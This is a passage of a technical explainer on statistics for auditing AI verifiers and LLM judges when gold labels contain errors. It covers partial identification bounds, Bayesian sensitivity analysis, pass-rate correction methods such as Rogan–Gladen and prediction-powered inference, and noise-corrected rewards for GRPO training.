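These bounds require outside knowledge of the gold error rates. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) found that an evaluator who has a panel of language models but lacks such knowledge cannot rule out any share of truly positive items from 0 to 1 when the models' errors may depend on one another in any way.

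Any distribution of verdicts could have come from a panel whose verdicts are unrelated to whether outputs are correct. Correct and incorrect outputs would then produce the same distribution of verdicts, so any proportion of correct outputs would fit the observed data. Assuming that correct outputs get at least as many acceptances as incorrect ones doesn't rule this out, because the assumption allows the numbers to be equal.

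Chen and colleagues prove that, however large the sample, a 95% confidence interval valid under these conditions must cover the entire range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time. Latent class models avoid this result only by assuming independence or a specific form of dependence.

Outside calibration restores the bounds. Suppose a separate validation study shows that a judge has a recall of at least r and a false-positive rate of at most f. If the judge accepts a share m of the outputs, the share π that is truly correct satisfies

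(m − f) / (1 − f) ≤ π ≤ m / r

Neither limit relies on independent errors. The upper limit holds because the judge accepts at least a share rπ of all outputs. The lower limit holds because the judge accepts at most all the correct outputs and a share f of the incorrect ones.

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 responses, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the 1,000, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a false-positive rate of 12.9%, so the bounds on the toxic share are 49.7% and 70.7%. Replacing the estimated accuracy with lower confidence limits widens them to 46.8% and 74.4%. Two weaker models gave wider ranges that contained GPT-4's, so adding them didn't narrow the bounds.

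The evaluator should also keep each model's verdicts separately. With only the number of models that flagged each response, the range would have been 34.8% to 73.1%, almost twice as wide as with GPT-4's own verdicts.

An auditor can also check how often the verifier and the gold labels are right when they agree. Suppose spot checks in the running audit establish that at least 99% of the outputs accepted by both are correct, and that at least 99% of those rejected by both are incorrect. The first group contains 55.9% of all outputs and the second 38.9%, so between 55.3% and 61.5% of all outputs must be correct.

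These methods all require the judge's accuracy on the calibration data to hold for the outputs being judged. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, the calibration data covered only 80% of an agent's attempts. The covered attempts contributed 44.5 percentage points to the agent's success rate. The other 20% could have been all failures or all successes, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the judge's accuracy on short attempts to all attempts gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below that range.

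### Acting on a wide range

Such ranges may be too wide to act on. For example, a developer might train with a verifier whose false-positive rate is 0.8% but not with one whose rate is 5.8%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reports that the width of such ranges is the main controversy about partial identification, and that many researchers prefer a single estimate even if it depends on fragile assumptions.

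He replies that the apparent precision of such an estimate comes from its assumptions, and readers who doubt those assumptions have no reason to accept it. Conclusions based on weak assumptions can win wider agreement. Obradović adds that any further assumption about shared errors can only select part of the identified set, so people who disagree about those errors can still agree on the set.

A wide range may also be enough for a decision. Ignoring sampling error, a developer who can tolerate a false-positive rate of 6% can use the verifier in the running audit no matter which errors it shares with the gold labels. A developer whose limit is 2% needs to know whether the verifier repeats fewer than 47 of the 200 gold errors, and can spend the remaining budget on finding out. Either developer could also weight the values in the range by a prior, but that requires a further assumption.

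Bounds that don't assume independent errors are sometimes too wide to show that a test is informative. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) examines an influential early study that recommended chest CT scans for detecting COVID-19. The scans had an apparent sensitivity of 96.5% and specificity of 25.6%. If PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, the scan's Youden's J could be anywhere from about −0.02 to 0.27. Because this range includes zero, the study can't establish that the scan carries any information about infection, and neither could a larger study with the same proportions. Obradović and Ziegler show that a doctor who prepares for the worst case would have no reason to order such a test, even if it were free.

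Wide ranges can still show which of two verifiers is better. Ameur and colleagues recommend ranking one agent above another only if the lower end of its range is above the upper end of the other's. In 1,000 simulated runs, rankings based on these ranges always included every agent's true rank, while rankings based on the midpoints of the ranges never ranked every agent correctly.

The same rule applies to the running verifier and the second verifier described earlier, which has a recall of 50% and a true false-positive rate of 2%. Without assumptions about shared errors, the second verifier's recall is between 47.7% and 51.0%, far below the running verifier's 91.8% to 95.1%. Its false-positive rate is between 0.5% and 5.5%, which overlaps almost entirely with the running verifier's 0.8% to 5.8%, so we can't tell from the audit which verifier accepts fewer incorrect outputs.

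## Bayesian sensitivity analysis

Bounds treat every value in a range alike, even when the auditor has good reason to think some values more likely than others. A *Bayesian* analysis uses that knowledge. The auditor assigns each unknown a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible each value was before the audit, and combines the priors with the audit table to get a *posterior distribution* for the verifier's error rates. This always gives an answer, even if many answers fit the data equally well, but the answer depends partly on the priors.

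### The model with independent errors

*Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) is the standard example. It analyzes two tests for the intestinal parasite *Strongyloides* in 162 Cambodian refugees in Montreal. Stool examination was positive in 25% of them and a blood test in 77%. Even if the tests' errors are assumed independent, there are five unknowns (the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity), but the two-by-two table of results has only three free cells, as with any two fallible tests of one population.

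Earlier methods fixed two of the unknowns at exact values, but Joseph and colleagues asked a panel of experts for a range for each test's sensitivity and specificity. They turned each range into a *Beta distribution*, a distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with its mean at the centre of the range and its standard deviation equal to a quarter of the width. A Beta(α, β) prior carries about as much information as a sample of α + β cases of which α were positive. The experts' range of 90% to 100% for the specificity of stool examination became Beta(71.25, 3.75), or about 75 patients' worth of information. They gave the prevalence a flat prior, which makes all values from 0 to 1 equally likely.

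They computed the posterior with a *Gibbs sampler*, which alternates between two random draws. It draws the number of truly infected people in each cell of the table given the current error rates and prevalence, then draws new error rates and a new prevalence given those numbers. After thousands of rounds, the drawn values follow the posterior. The median prevalence was 76%, with a 95% *credible interval* (a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability) of 52% to 91%.

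Fixing the blood test's sensitivity and specificity would have hidden much of this uncertainty. Using that test alone, Joseph and colleagues obtained an interval for prevalence of 23% to 99%. If they had fixed sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 70%, the interval would have been 78% to 99%.

### Adding dependence

Dendukuri and Joseph re-analysed the data on the same refugees with two more unknowns, the covariance between the tests' errors among infected people and the covariance among uninfected people. They say at least four of the seven unknowns need informative priors because the data have only three free cells. They kept the experts' priors on the four error rates and, knowing nothing about the covariances, gave each one a flat prior from zero to its largest possible value, which allows only positive dependence.

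The median prevalence rose to 85%, with an interval of 54% to 99%. Fixing both covariances at their maximum raised it to 91%. Estimated sensitivity fell from 31% to 27% for stool examination and from 89% to 83% for the blood test, because the model no longer treated all agreement between the tests as a sign of accuracy.

Experts also disagreed about the specificity of the blood test. A pessimistic prior of 35% to 70% gave a prevalence between 53% and 99%, and an optimistic prior of 70% to 100% gave a prevalence between 76% and 99%. All of these analyses support a prevalence of more than half among the refugees, but only the one with the optimistic prior supports a prevalence of more than three quarters.

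### Probabilistic bias analysis

An auditor can get most of the benefit without a Gibbs sampler. Epidemiologists use a simpler simulation called *probabilistic bias analysis* or Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis. For a verifier audit, the steps are:

1. Draw a gold false-reject rate and a gold false-accept rate from their priors.
2. Draw a value for dependence, such as the number of gold errors that the verifier repeats.
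3. Compute the recall and false-positive rate that these values imply for the audit table.
4. Discard the draw if it implies a negative count anywhere in the corrected table.
5. Add sampling error by replacing the four observed counts with randomly drawn ones and repeating steps 3 and 4.
6. After several thousand draws, report the median and the middle 95% of the results.

For step 5, the auditor can use a result that *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* (Broemeling, 2011) applies to ordinary two-by-two tables. Under a flat prior, the four cell shares have a *Dirichlet* posterior whose parameters are the cell counts plus one. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to several shares that add up to 1.

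*Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* used this procedure to correct case counts for incomplete and inaccurate testing, and calls it semi-Bayesian because it has priors for the error rates but no formal likelihood connecting them to the data. Every draw that survives step 4 counts equally. A fully Bayesian analysis also needs priors for the verifier's own rates and the share of correct outputs, and it weights each draw by how well it fits the data and all the priors together.

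The two methods often give similar results. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* (Gustafson and McCandless, 2010) used both to allow for an unmeasured confounder in a study of coffee and pancreatic cancer. The simulation gave an odds ratio between 1.64 and 4.59, and re-weighting the same draws gave one between 1.69 and 4.79. MacLehose and Gustafson (2012) found that the two methods can differ substantially for misclassified data, but mostly under unrealistic priors that are fairly easy to detect.

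### The running audit with a prior on the gold false-reject rate

In the earlier example, an auditor checked 1,000 correct outputs and found 20 that the gold labels rejected. A Beta(20, 980) prior on the gold false-reject rate expresses this evidence, with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. The gold false-accept rate stays fixed at 2%, and the errors are assumed to be independent.

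As before, uncertainty about the gold false-reject rate contributes 0.65 points to the standard deviation of the corrected false-positive rate, and sampling error in the audit contributes 0.31. Together they give √(0.65² + 0.31²) = 0.72, so by a normal approximation the 95% interval is

1.0% ± 1.96 × 0.72%, or about 0% to 2.4%

after cutting off the negative values. With a gold rate of exactly 2%, the interval was 0.4% to 1.6%.

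About 8% of the draws from the prior are above 2.67%, the highest gold false-reject rate that the table allows. Discarding them before taking percentiles gives an interval of 0.1% to 2.3% and a median of 1.1%.

Re-weighting the rest would make little difference in this audit. With independent errors, any gold false-reject rate below 2.67% can reproduce the table exactly, given suitable values for the verifier's two rates and the share of correct outputs. With flat priors on those three quantities, the weights differ by less than 5% between gold false-reject rates of 1% and 2.67%.

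### A prior for shared errors

When both gold error rates are 2%, the verifier is expected to repeat 6.8 gold errors by chance. Each repeated error beyond that raises the estimated false-positive rate by 0.025 points, so a prior that allows only positive dependence between the verifier's errors and the gold errors can only raise the estimate.

How far the estimate moves depends on the prior. Suppose the auditor puts a uniform prior on the share of gold errors that the verifier repeats, from the chance level to 100%, with separate priors for the 80 wrong acceptances and the 120 wrong rejections. This resembles the flat covariance priors that Dendukuri and Joseph used. On average, the verifier then repeats about 103 of the 200 gold errors and has a false-positive rate of 3.4%. The 95% interval for that rate is 1.5% to 5.3%, before any other uncertainty is added.

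An auditor who doubts that errors overlap much could use a prior with most of its weight near independence. If the verifier repeats, on average, only a tenth of the gold errors that it wouldn't repeat by chance, the estimate is about 1.5%. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) discusses a prior that gives some probability to the assumption holding exactly. With half the weight on exact independence and half on the flat prior, the posterior has two separate humps, one near 1% and a broader one around 3.4%, so its mean of about 2.2% describes neither possibility well.

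### Why more data does not settle the answer

Unlike in an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the posterior here does not narrow to a single value as the sample grows, and the prior continues to matter. Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, explains why by rewriting the unknowns as two groups, with the distribution of the data depending only on the first. In the running audit, the first group is the three free cell shares of the table. If errors are independent and the gold false-accept rate is known, the second group is just the gold false-reject rate.

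The data inform the gold false-reject rate only through the cell shares. As the audit grows, the cell shares become known more precisely, and the posterior for the gold false-reject rate approaches its prior distribution given those shares. With unlimited outputs and the Beta(20, 980) prior, the upper end of the normal interval would fall only from 2.4% to 2.3%. Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph, in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, therefore warn that even an infinite sample is sometimes too small for a precise estimate.

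The audit can still revise a prior, because the cell shares limit which gold rates are possible. Gustafson calls this *indirect learning*. For example, a Beta(2, 98) prior on the gold false-reject rate has the same mean of 2% but is equivalent to only 100 checked outputs. A quarter of its draws are above the table's limit of 2.67%, and discarding them lowers the median gold false-reject rate from 1.7% to 1.3%. With fewer label errors, more of the apparent false positives are the verifier's own, so its median false-positive rate rises to 2.0%. The table can't revise the relative plausibility of 1% and 2%, because it allows both. It also doesn't revise a Beta(20, 980) prior on the gold false-accept rate, because it excludes only values above 8.8%, where this prior has almost no weight.

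The coffee study shows the same asymmetry in real data. To allow for people misreporting whether they drank coffee, Gustafson and McCandless gave the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity identical priors with a mean of 90%. About 95% of the cancer patients said they drank coffee. A questionnaire that is better than chance can't classify a larger share of people as drinkers than its sensitivity, so the data ruled out many of the lower values of sensitivity. The posterior for specificity stayed close to its prior.

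Statisticians have long disagreed about how much unidentifiability matters in Bayesian analysis. Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach" (quoted in San Martín and González, 2010). Poirier replied in 1998 that an analysis is always possible with a proper prior (one whose total probability is 1), but that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because the data remain uninformative about some quantities.

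### Flat priors are not neutral

A flat prior can still add information, even when an auditor chooses it because they know nothing about an error rate, since a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another. Joseph and colleagues gave prevalence a flat prior. Combined with their priors on stool examination, it implied a median of 84% for the share of positive results that are correct, before they had used any data.

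The flat priors for shared errors have the same problem. The probability that the false-positive rate is below 2% is about 9% if every share of repeated errors is equally likely in each class separately, and about 21% if every total number of repeated errors is equally likely. Either prior could be described as uninformative, and the audit table gives no reason to prefer one.

In a full posterior, the prior on the verifier's false-positive rate raises the same issue. A flat prior from 0 to 100% puts a 1% probability on rates below 1%, while a log-flat prior (flat on the logarithm of the rate) from 0.01% to 100% puts 50% there. With the Beta(20, 980) prior and independent errors, switching from the flat prior to the log-flat one lowers the posterior median from about 1.1% to about 0.35%. Probabilistic bias analysis has no explicit prior on the verifier's rate, but in this audit it gives nearly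 the same answer as the flat prior, so it isn't neutral either.

### What to report

Readers need to know where each prior came from. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, a review of software for such analyses, notes that the observed data can't supply these values, so researchers usually take them from outside sources such as validation studies. An average over many studies can be misleadingly precise. Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, took priors for two tuberculosis tests from a meta-analysis, then repeated the analysis with a prior wide enough to cover the confidence interval of every study in it. An auditor who takes a gold error rate from other benchmarks should also repeat the analysis with a prior wide enough to cover the published rates, because they vary widely.

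An audit report should also give the results under alternative priors. The next table shows them for the running audit, with approximate figures that include sampling error. The last column assumes a developer who will use the verifier only if its false-positive rate is at most 2%.

| Gold false-reject rate | Gold errors repeated beyond chance | Median | 95% interval | Probability above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
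| Exactly 2% | None | 1.0% | 0.4% to 1.6% | Under 1% |
| Beta(20, 980) | None | 1.1% | 0.1% to 2.3% | 8% |
| Beta(2, 98) | None | 2.0% | 0.1% to 3.7% | 50% |
| Beta(20, 980) | A tenth on average | 1.5% | 0.2% to 2.8% | 25% |
| Beta(20, 980) | Any share equally likely | 3.4% | 1.2% to 5.4% | 89% |

The developer's decision depends almost entirely on the choice of row, but sometimes the prior matters much less. *Cat exposure and asthma outcomes in a cohort of children* reports results under three priors for the study's sensitivity in detecting cat exposure, centred on 30%, 50% and 60%. For asthma attacks, the median odds ratio was 0.89 or 0.90 under each prior, and every interval included 1.

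A *tipping-point analysis* asks which assumption would change the decision, and needs no prior. If the errors are independent, the corrected false-positive rate equals 2% when the gold false-reject rate is 1.3%. The developer would accept the verifier if the gold labels are worse than that and reject it if they are better, since the verifier itself must then be responsible for more of the apparent false positives. If the verifier repeats some gold errors, the tipping point moves:

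| Gold false-reject rate | Repeated gold errors that bring the false-positive rate to 2% |
|---|---|
| 1.3% | 6 (the number expected by chance) |
| 1.5% | 17 |
| 2.0% | 47 |
| 2.5% | 77 |

A reader who believes that the labels reject 2% of correct outputs and share about 20 errors with the verifier can see that the verifier passes. Medical studies report similar calculations. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* calculates how much undocumented stress in the comparison group would make the observed results consistent with true hazard ratios of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5.

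### Priors or plain bounds

The main argument for priors is that bounds give the most extreme combination of assumptions as much weight as any other. For example, with gold error rates between 1% and 3%, the upper bound of 6.9% is reached only if those rates are at the edge of their range and the verifier repeats every gold error. Gustafson and McCandless make the same objection to combining the lowest and highest confidence limits from a set of scenarios. Joseph and colleagues add that listing results under different fixed values gives readers no way to combine them.

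Even rough priors can work well. Gustafson simulated two tests with independent errors on 2,000 people and estimated prevalence using a prior under which both tests were good but imperfect. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points. Although the Hui–Walter model is identified, its error with flat priors was 6.4 points, because prevalence in the two populations differed by only 7 points.

In a second simulation, one test's true specificity was 65%, far below what the prior suggested. The error with the same prior was 7.6 points, still below Hui–Walter's 13.3 points, but the 80% credible intervals contained the true prevalence in only 4% of data sets. Credible intervals have their stated coverage on average if the true values come from the prior. An auditor can't check whether they do from the audit table.

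The running audit has the same weakness. Its errors are independent and its true rate is 1.0%, a value that the last row of the table of rival priors excludes. In the version where the verifier shares 80 wrong acceptances with the gold labels, the true rate is 3.0%, which the Beta(20, 980) prior with independent errors would exclude. The identified set of 0.8% to 5.8% contains both values.

*Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) measured how much a posterior adds once the data have revealed the identified set. In an example about patients who don't follow their assigned treatment, weighting the values in the set by the full prior typically gave the true value a 15% higher posterior density than truncating the prior for the treatment effect to the set. Information in the data beyond the set added only another 2.4%, and about 0.3% in a second example. Nearly all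 the gain from weighting therefore came from the prior, and the comparison drew the true values from that same prior.

A prior based on a random re-check of the gold labels is more trustworthy than one chosen without knowing how many errors the verifier shares with those labels. In the running audit, the auditor could reasonably use the Beta(20, 980) prior for the gold false-reject rate, because there is good evidence for it, and report plain bounds over the number of shared errors, because there is no evidence about that number.

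## Using corrected error rates for pass rates and rewards

Developers use a verifier's recall and false-positive rate mainly to estimate a model's *pass rate* and to adjust rewards in reinforcement learning. The pass rate is the share of the model's outputs that are truly correct, and developers estimate it from the share that the verifier accepts. Gold-label errors can shift this estimate by several percentage points, but they usually don't affect the adjusted rewards once the training algorithm has normalised those rewards.

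### Estimating a pass rate

If a share θ of a model's outputs is correct, the verifier accepts a share m = F + Jθ, where F is its false-positive rate and J is its recall R minus F. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for θ:

θ = (m − F) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula again, with the error rates of the judge instead of those of the gold labels.

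Suppose a developer uses the verifier from the running audit on a new model that gets 20% of its outputs right. The verifier accepts 1% + 0.94 × 20% = 19.8% of them, and the formula recovers the 20% if the developer uses the verifier's true error rates. But the developer may have only the apparent rates from the audit, a recall of 93.7% and a false-positive rate of 3.8%. These give an estimate of (0.198 − 0.0379) / 0.8995, or 17.8%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 19.8%.

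Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set that people have labeled, and they treat those labels as the truth. Their confidence interval allows for the limited size of both data sets. Its variance is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − θ)² F(1 − F)/n₀ + θ² R(1 − R)/n₁] / J²

for n judged outputs and a calibration set with n₀ incorrect and n₁ correct outputs. The last two terms are rarely equal, so the method labels a small pilot sample first and then decides how many outputs of each class to add. For the running verifier and a pass rate of 60%, about three quarters of the calibration outputs should be correct ones. None of the terms represents errors in the human labels. A larger calibration set would therefore narrow the interval around the wrong value.

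### Judges that carry little information

Dividing by J² makes the estimate very imprecise when J is small. A weak judge with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%, for example, has a J of 0.2. With 10,000 verdicts and a random calibration sample of 1,000 outputs, 60% of them correct, the corrected pass rate has a standard error of 8.1 percentage points. The 1,000 labels alone would give a standard error of 1.55 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate without the judge.

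Some real judges are weaker still. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade another language model's answers to biology questions. The judge's J was 0.094, with a 95% interval from −0.056 to 0.247. Because the interval includes zero, the sign of the denominator is uncertain.

The correction cannot estimate a defect rate from a judge that never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, the gate that passed or failed each conversation with a food-ordering system missed all 23 confirmed defects. If that gate never flags anything, its recall for defects and its false-positive rate are both zero, so the formula becomes 0 / 0 and any defect rate would fit.

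The cause was the software around the judge. The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate did not use these notes. It failed a conversation only if the system stopped responding or broke a hard-coded check. Calibrating the notes against human review might have produced a usable estimate, but calibrating the gate's verdicts could not.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) avoids estimating the judge's error rates. It starts from the judge's acceptance rate on all the outputs and corrects it by the average error on a random labeled sample:

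pass rate = share accepted overall − (share accepted in the sample − share labeled correct in the sample)

For the new model, suppose the verifier accepts 205 of 1,000 sampled outputs and perfect labels mark 209 as correct. The verifier's acceptance rate is 0.4 points too low on the sample, so the estimated pass rate is 19.8% plus 0.4 points, or 20.2%.

PPI++ refines PPI by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. For a useless judge, the weight is close to zero and the estimate is nearly the average of the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples if the labeled outputs are a random sample of those being evaluated. For accept-or-reject verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance possible,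 which Tenenbein's estimator had already achieved in 1970.

The difference is small for a good verifier and large for a weak judge. These are the standard errors, in percentage points, for a pass rate of 60%, with 10,000 verdicts and 1,000 perfectly labeled outputs:

| Method | Running verifier (J = 0.94) | Weak judge (J = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.80 | 8.14 |
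| PPI | 0.76 | 2.05 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.71 | 1.52 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues also treat the human label as the truth. If the labels contain errors, PPI estimates the share of outputs that those labels would mark as correct. With the 2% gold error rates of the running audit, that share is 0.02 + 0.96θ. The next table compares this with the Rogan–Gladen estimate based on the audit's apparent rates, ignoring sampling error:

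| True pass rate | Accepted by the verifier | Rogan–Gladen, apparent rates | PPI, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 19.8% | 17.8% | 21.2% |
| 60% | 57.4% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| 80% | 76.2% | 80.5% | 78.8% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 96.2% | 93.2% |

Errors in the gold labels bias both methods' estimates. The two estimates agree for a model with a true pass rate of 60%, because the apparent error rates come from an audit in which 60% of outputs were correct. The Rogan–Gladen estimate overstates the difference between two models by 4.5%, while PPI understates it by 4%. For a model that is right only 5% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less than half the true pass rate, and the PPI estimate is more than a third too high.

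A developer who knows the gold error rates can correct the PPI estimate afterwards. For the model with a 20% pass rate, the correction gives (21.2% − 2%) / 0.96 = 20%. The correction never uses the verifier's error rates, so it doesn't require the verifier and the gold labels to err independently, but it does require the gold error rates to be the same for the new model's outputs.

### Carrying error rates over to another model

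PPI needs labels for every model that the developer evaluates. The Rogan–Gladen formula seems to avoid this labeling, and Lee and colleagues recommend it partly because it remains unbiased under a shift between the calibration data and the outputs being judged. Fiedler states that this requires the judge's verdict to depend only on whether an output is correct and not, for example, on which model wrote it.

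Gold-label errors can make the method fail even when that condition holds, because apparent error rates vary with the share of correct outputs. Rates from an audit in which 60% of outputs were correct are therefore wrong for a model that is correct 5% of the time.

The true rates may also change from one model to another. Ameur and colleagues derive the resulting bias. If the calibration rates are R₀ and F₀, with J₀ = R₀ − F₀, and the rates on the new model's outputs are R₁ and F₁, then

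bias = [θ(R₁ − R₀) + (1 − θ)(F₁ − F₀)] / J₀

Suppose the running verifier's recall falls from 95% to 85% on the new outputs and its false-positive rate rises from 1% to 11%. A pass rate corrected with the old error rates is then 6.4 percentage points too high for a model whose true pass rate is 20%, and 6.4 points too low for one whose true pass rate is 80%. At 50% the two changes cancel, so a correct estimate for one model doesn't show that the old error rates still hold on the new outputs.

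For agents, error rates can vary greatly with the length of the recorded attempt. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' attempts with expert labels. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. When the analysts calibrated a judge on all agents but one and applied the correction to the remaining agent, the bias ranged from +9.7 to −18.6 percentage points. A majority vote over repeated calls to a judge doesn't reliably help, because if the judge is usually wrong about long attempts, the vote will be wrong even more often than a single call.

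Correction is particularly unreliable for comparing two models. Fiedler simulated two models whose true pass rates differ by 5 points and corrected both pass rates with error rates measured on the first model. In one series, J was fixed at 0.3 for the first model and varied for the second. Once J reached 0.6 for the second model, the corrected estimate of the difference was more biased than the estimate from raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

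The same thing happened with real models. On the biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.094 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.382 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In the more severely affected of Fiedler's two subjects, using one calibration for all models gave a confidently negative estimate for a difference that was actually positive.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a calibration between models. If the interval for the difference in J is far from zero, the developer shouldn't share the calibration. An interval that includes zero is necessary for sharing but not sufficient. The check needs labels for each model, which cancels much of the labeling that sharing would save. Errors in the gold labels can also distort the check, because apparent J varies with the pass rate even when true J does not.

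### Random audits of each agent

In November 2026, Ameur and colleagues compared carried-over corrections with random human audits on a partly simulated benchmark of four agents. The carried-over correction used the exact average error rates from the calibration data, so those rates had no sampling error. Its largest bias was still 24.5 percentage points. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs.

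The audits used augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW). A model first predicts the probability that each attempt succeeded. If an attempt is audited, AIPW adds to its prediction the difference between the human label and the prediction, divided by the attempt's probability of selection. As with ATLAS, this weighting keeps the average unbiased even if the predictions are poor. PPI with a random sample works on the same principle, but AIPW also lets auditors select some attempts more often than others. The largest bias was below 0.003 with either uniform or targeted random audits. The intervals contained the true rate 93.9% of the time with uniform audits and 95.0% of the time with targeted audits.

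Grouping attempts by type and correcting each group separately required far more calibration data. In a second simulation with 48 groups, 600 calibration labels covered groups containing 21% of the new agent's attempts, and 4,800 labels covered 80%. The correction's average error fell from 18.8 to 7.7 percentage points as the calibration set grew. Auditing a random 12% of the new agent's attempts gave an average error of about 2 points.

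All of these results assume that the human labels are correct. With the gold error rates of the running audit, the estimate for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time would be 1.2 points too high, four times the largest bias remaining after the audits in the simulation. If the error rates were the same for every agent, the ranking would still be correct. But experts, like the judges, may overlook more failures in long attempts. Random selection doesn't reveal such errors, so the ranking could favour agents that produce long attempts.

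### Correcting the reward

Rewards need the same kind of correction because a correct output earns R on average instead of 1, and an incorrect one earns F instead of 0. To restore the intended averages, the developer looks for a corrected reward αr + β, where r is the verifier's 1 or 0:

αR + β = 1

αF + β = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives α = 1 / J, and therefore β = −F / J. The corrected reward is

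(r − F) / J

For the verifier in the running example, an accepted output gets a reward of 0.99 / 0.94 = 1.053 and a rejected one gets −0.01 / 0.94 = −0.011. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from earlier work on learning from noisy labels.

With the apparent rates, the two rewards would be 1.070 and −0.042. Correct outputs would then earn 1.014 on average and incorrect ones −0.031. These errors seem to matter, but GRPO compares each reward with the others for the same prompt. If F and J are constant within the group, subtracting the group mean removes F:

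corrected reward − corrected mean = (r − mean) / J

The standard deviation of the corrected rewards is also 1 / J times the original one. Most implementations add a small constant ε to it to avoid dividing by zero, so the advantage becomes

[(r − mean) / J] / [(standard deviation) / J + ε] = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + Jε)

The correction only replaces ε with Jε. If one of eight outputs is accepted and ε is 0.0001, using the running verifier's J of 0.94 changes the advantages by about 0.002%. Gold-label errors that raise the estimated false-positive rate from 1% to 3.8% therefore make practically no difference to the training update. But a negative estimate of J would reverse the sign of every advantage.

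The correction does not cancel in every training setup:

- **No division by the standard deviation.** Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean but omits the division. F still cancels, while 1 / J multiplies every advantage.
- **Other reward terms.** If the developer adds a length penalty before normalising, dividing by J changes the verifier's weight relative to that penalty.
- **Different error rates within a group.** Suppose the verifier accepts 1% of plainly written wrong outputs but 20% of polished ones. Without a correction, the model has a reason to write polished wrong outputs. Correcting each style with its own rates removes the incentive, but a single average rate cancels and leaves it in place.

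The verifier's errors still weaken GRPO updates despite the cancellation. El Mansouri and colleagues show that random errors multiply the expected update for a prompt by J times the true standard deviation of the rewards divided by the observed one. For the verifier in the running example, this weakens the update by about 6% when the model gets half of its outputs right, 12% when it gets 5% right and 32% when it gets 1% right.

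According to Gupta and Joshi, the theoretical model in *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, predicts that when J is positive, random errors only slow learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to test whether more compute makes up for verifier errors. The gap in accuracy persisted even with many more outputs per prompt.

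### Reported gains from corrected rewards

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction on small language models, using one pair of error rates for all prompts. For Dr. GRPO, such a correction only multiplies every advantage by the same number, which has much the same effect as weakening the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Yet the measured gains were sometimes large:

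| Model and task | False-positive rate, recall | 1 / J | Uncorrected accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K, simulated errors | 10%, 80% | 1.4 | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K, simulated errors | 10%, 80% | 1.4 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K, AceMath reward model | 2.0%, 60.8% | 1.7 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, code, Mistral reward model | 53%, 76.7% | 4.2 | 9.0% | 10.5% |

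With perfect rewards, the Llama model in the first row reached only 65.7%, so removing the effect of verifier errors can't explain all of its gain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. A simpler possibility is that the original training settings made updates too small and the larger advantages compensated. Gupta and Joshi point out that these experiments omitted the clipping that GRPO normally uses to limit updates, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points. A fair comparison would require tuning update size separately for the corrected and uncorrected runs.

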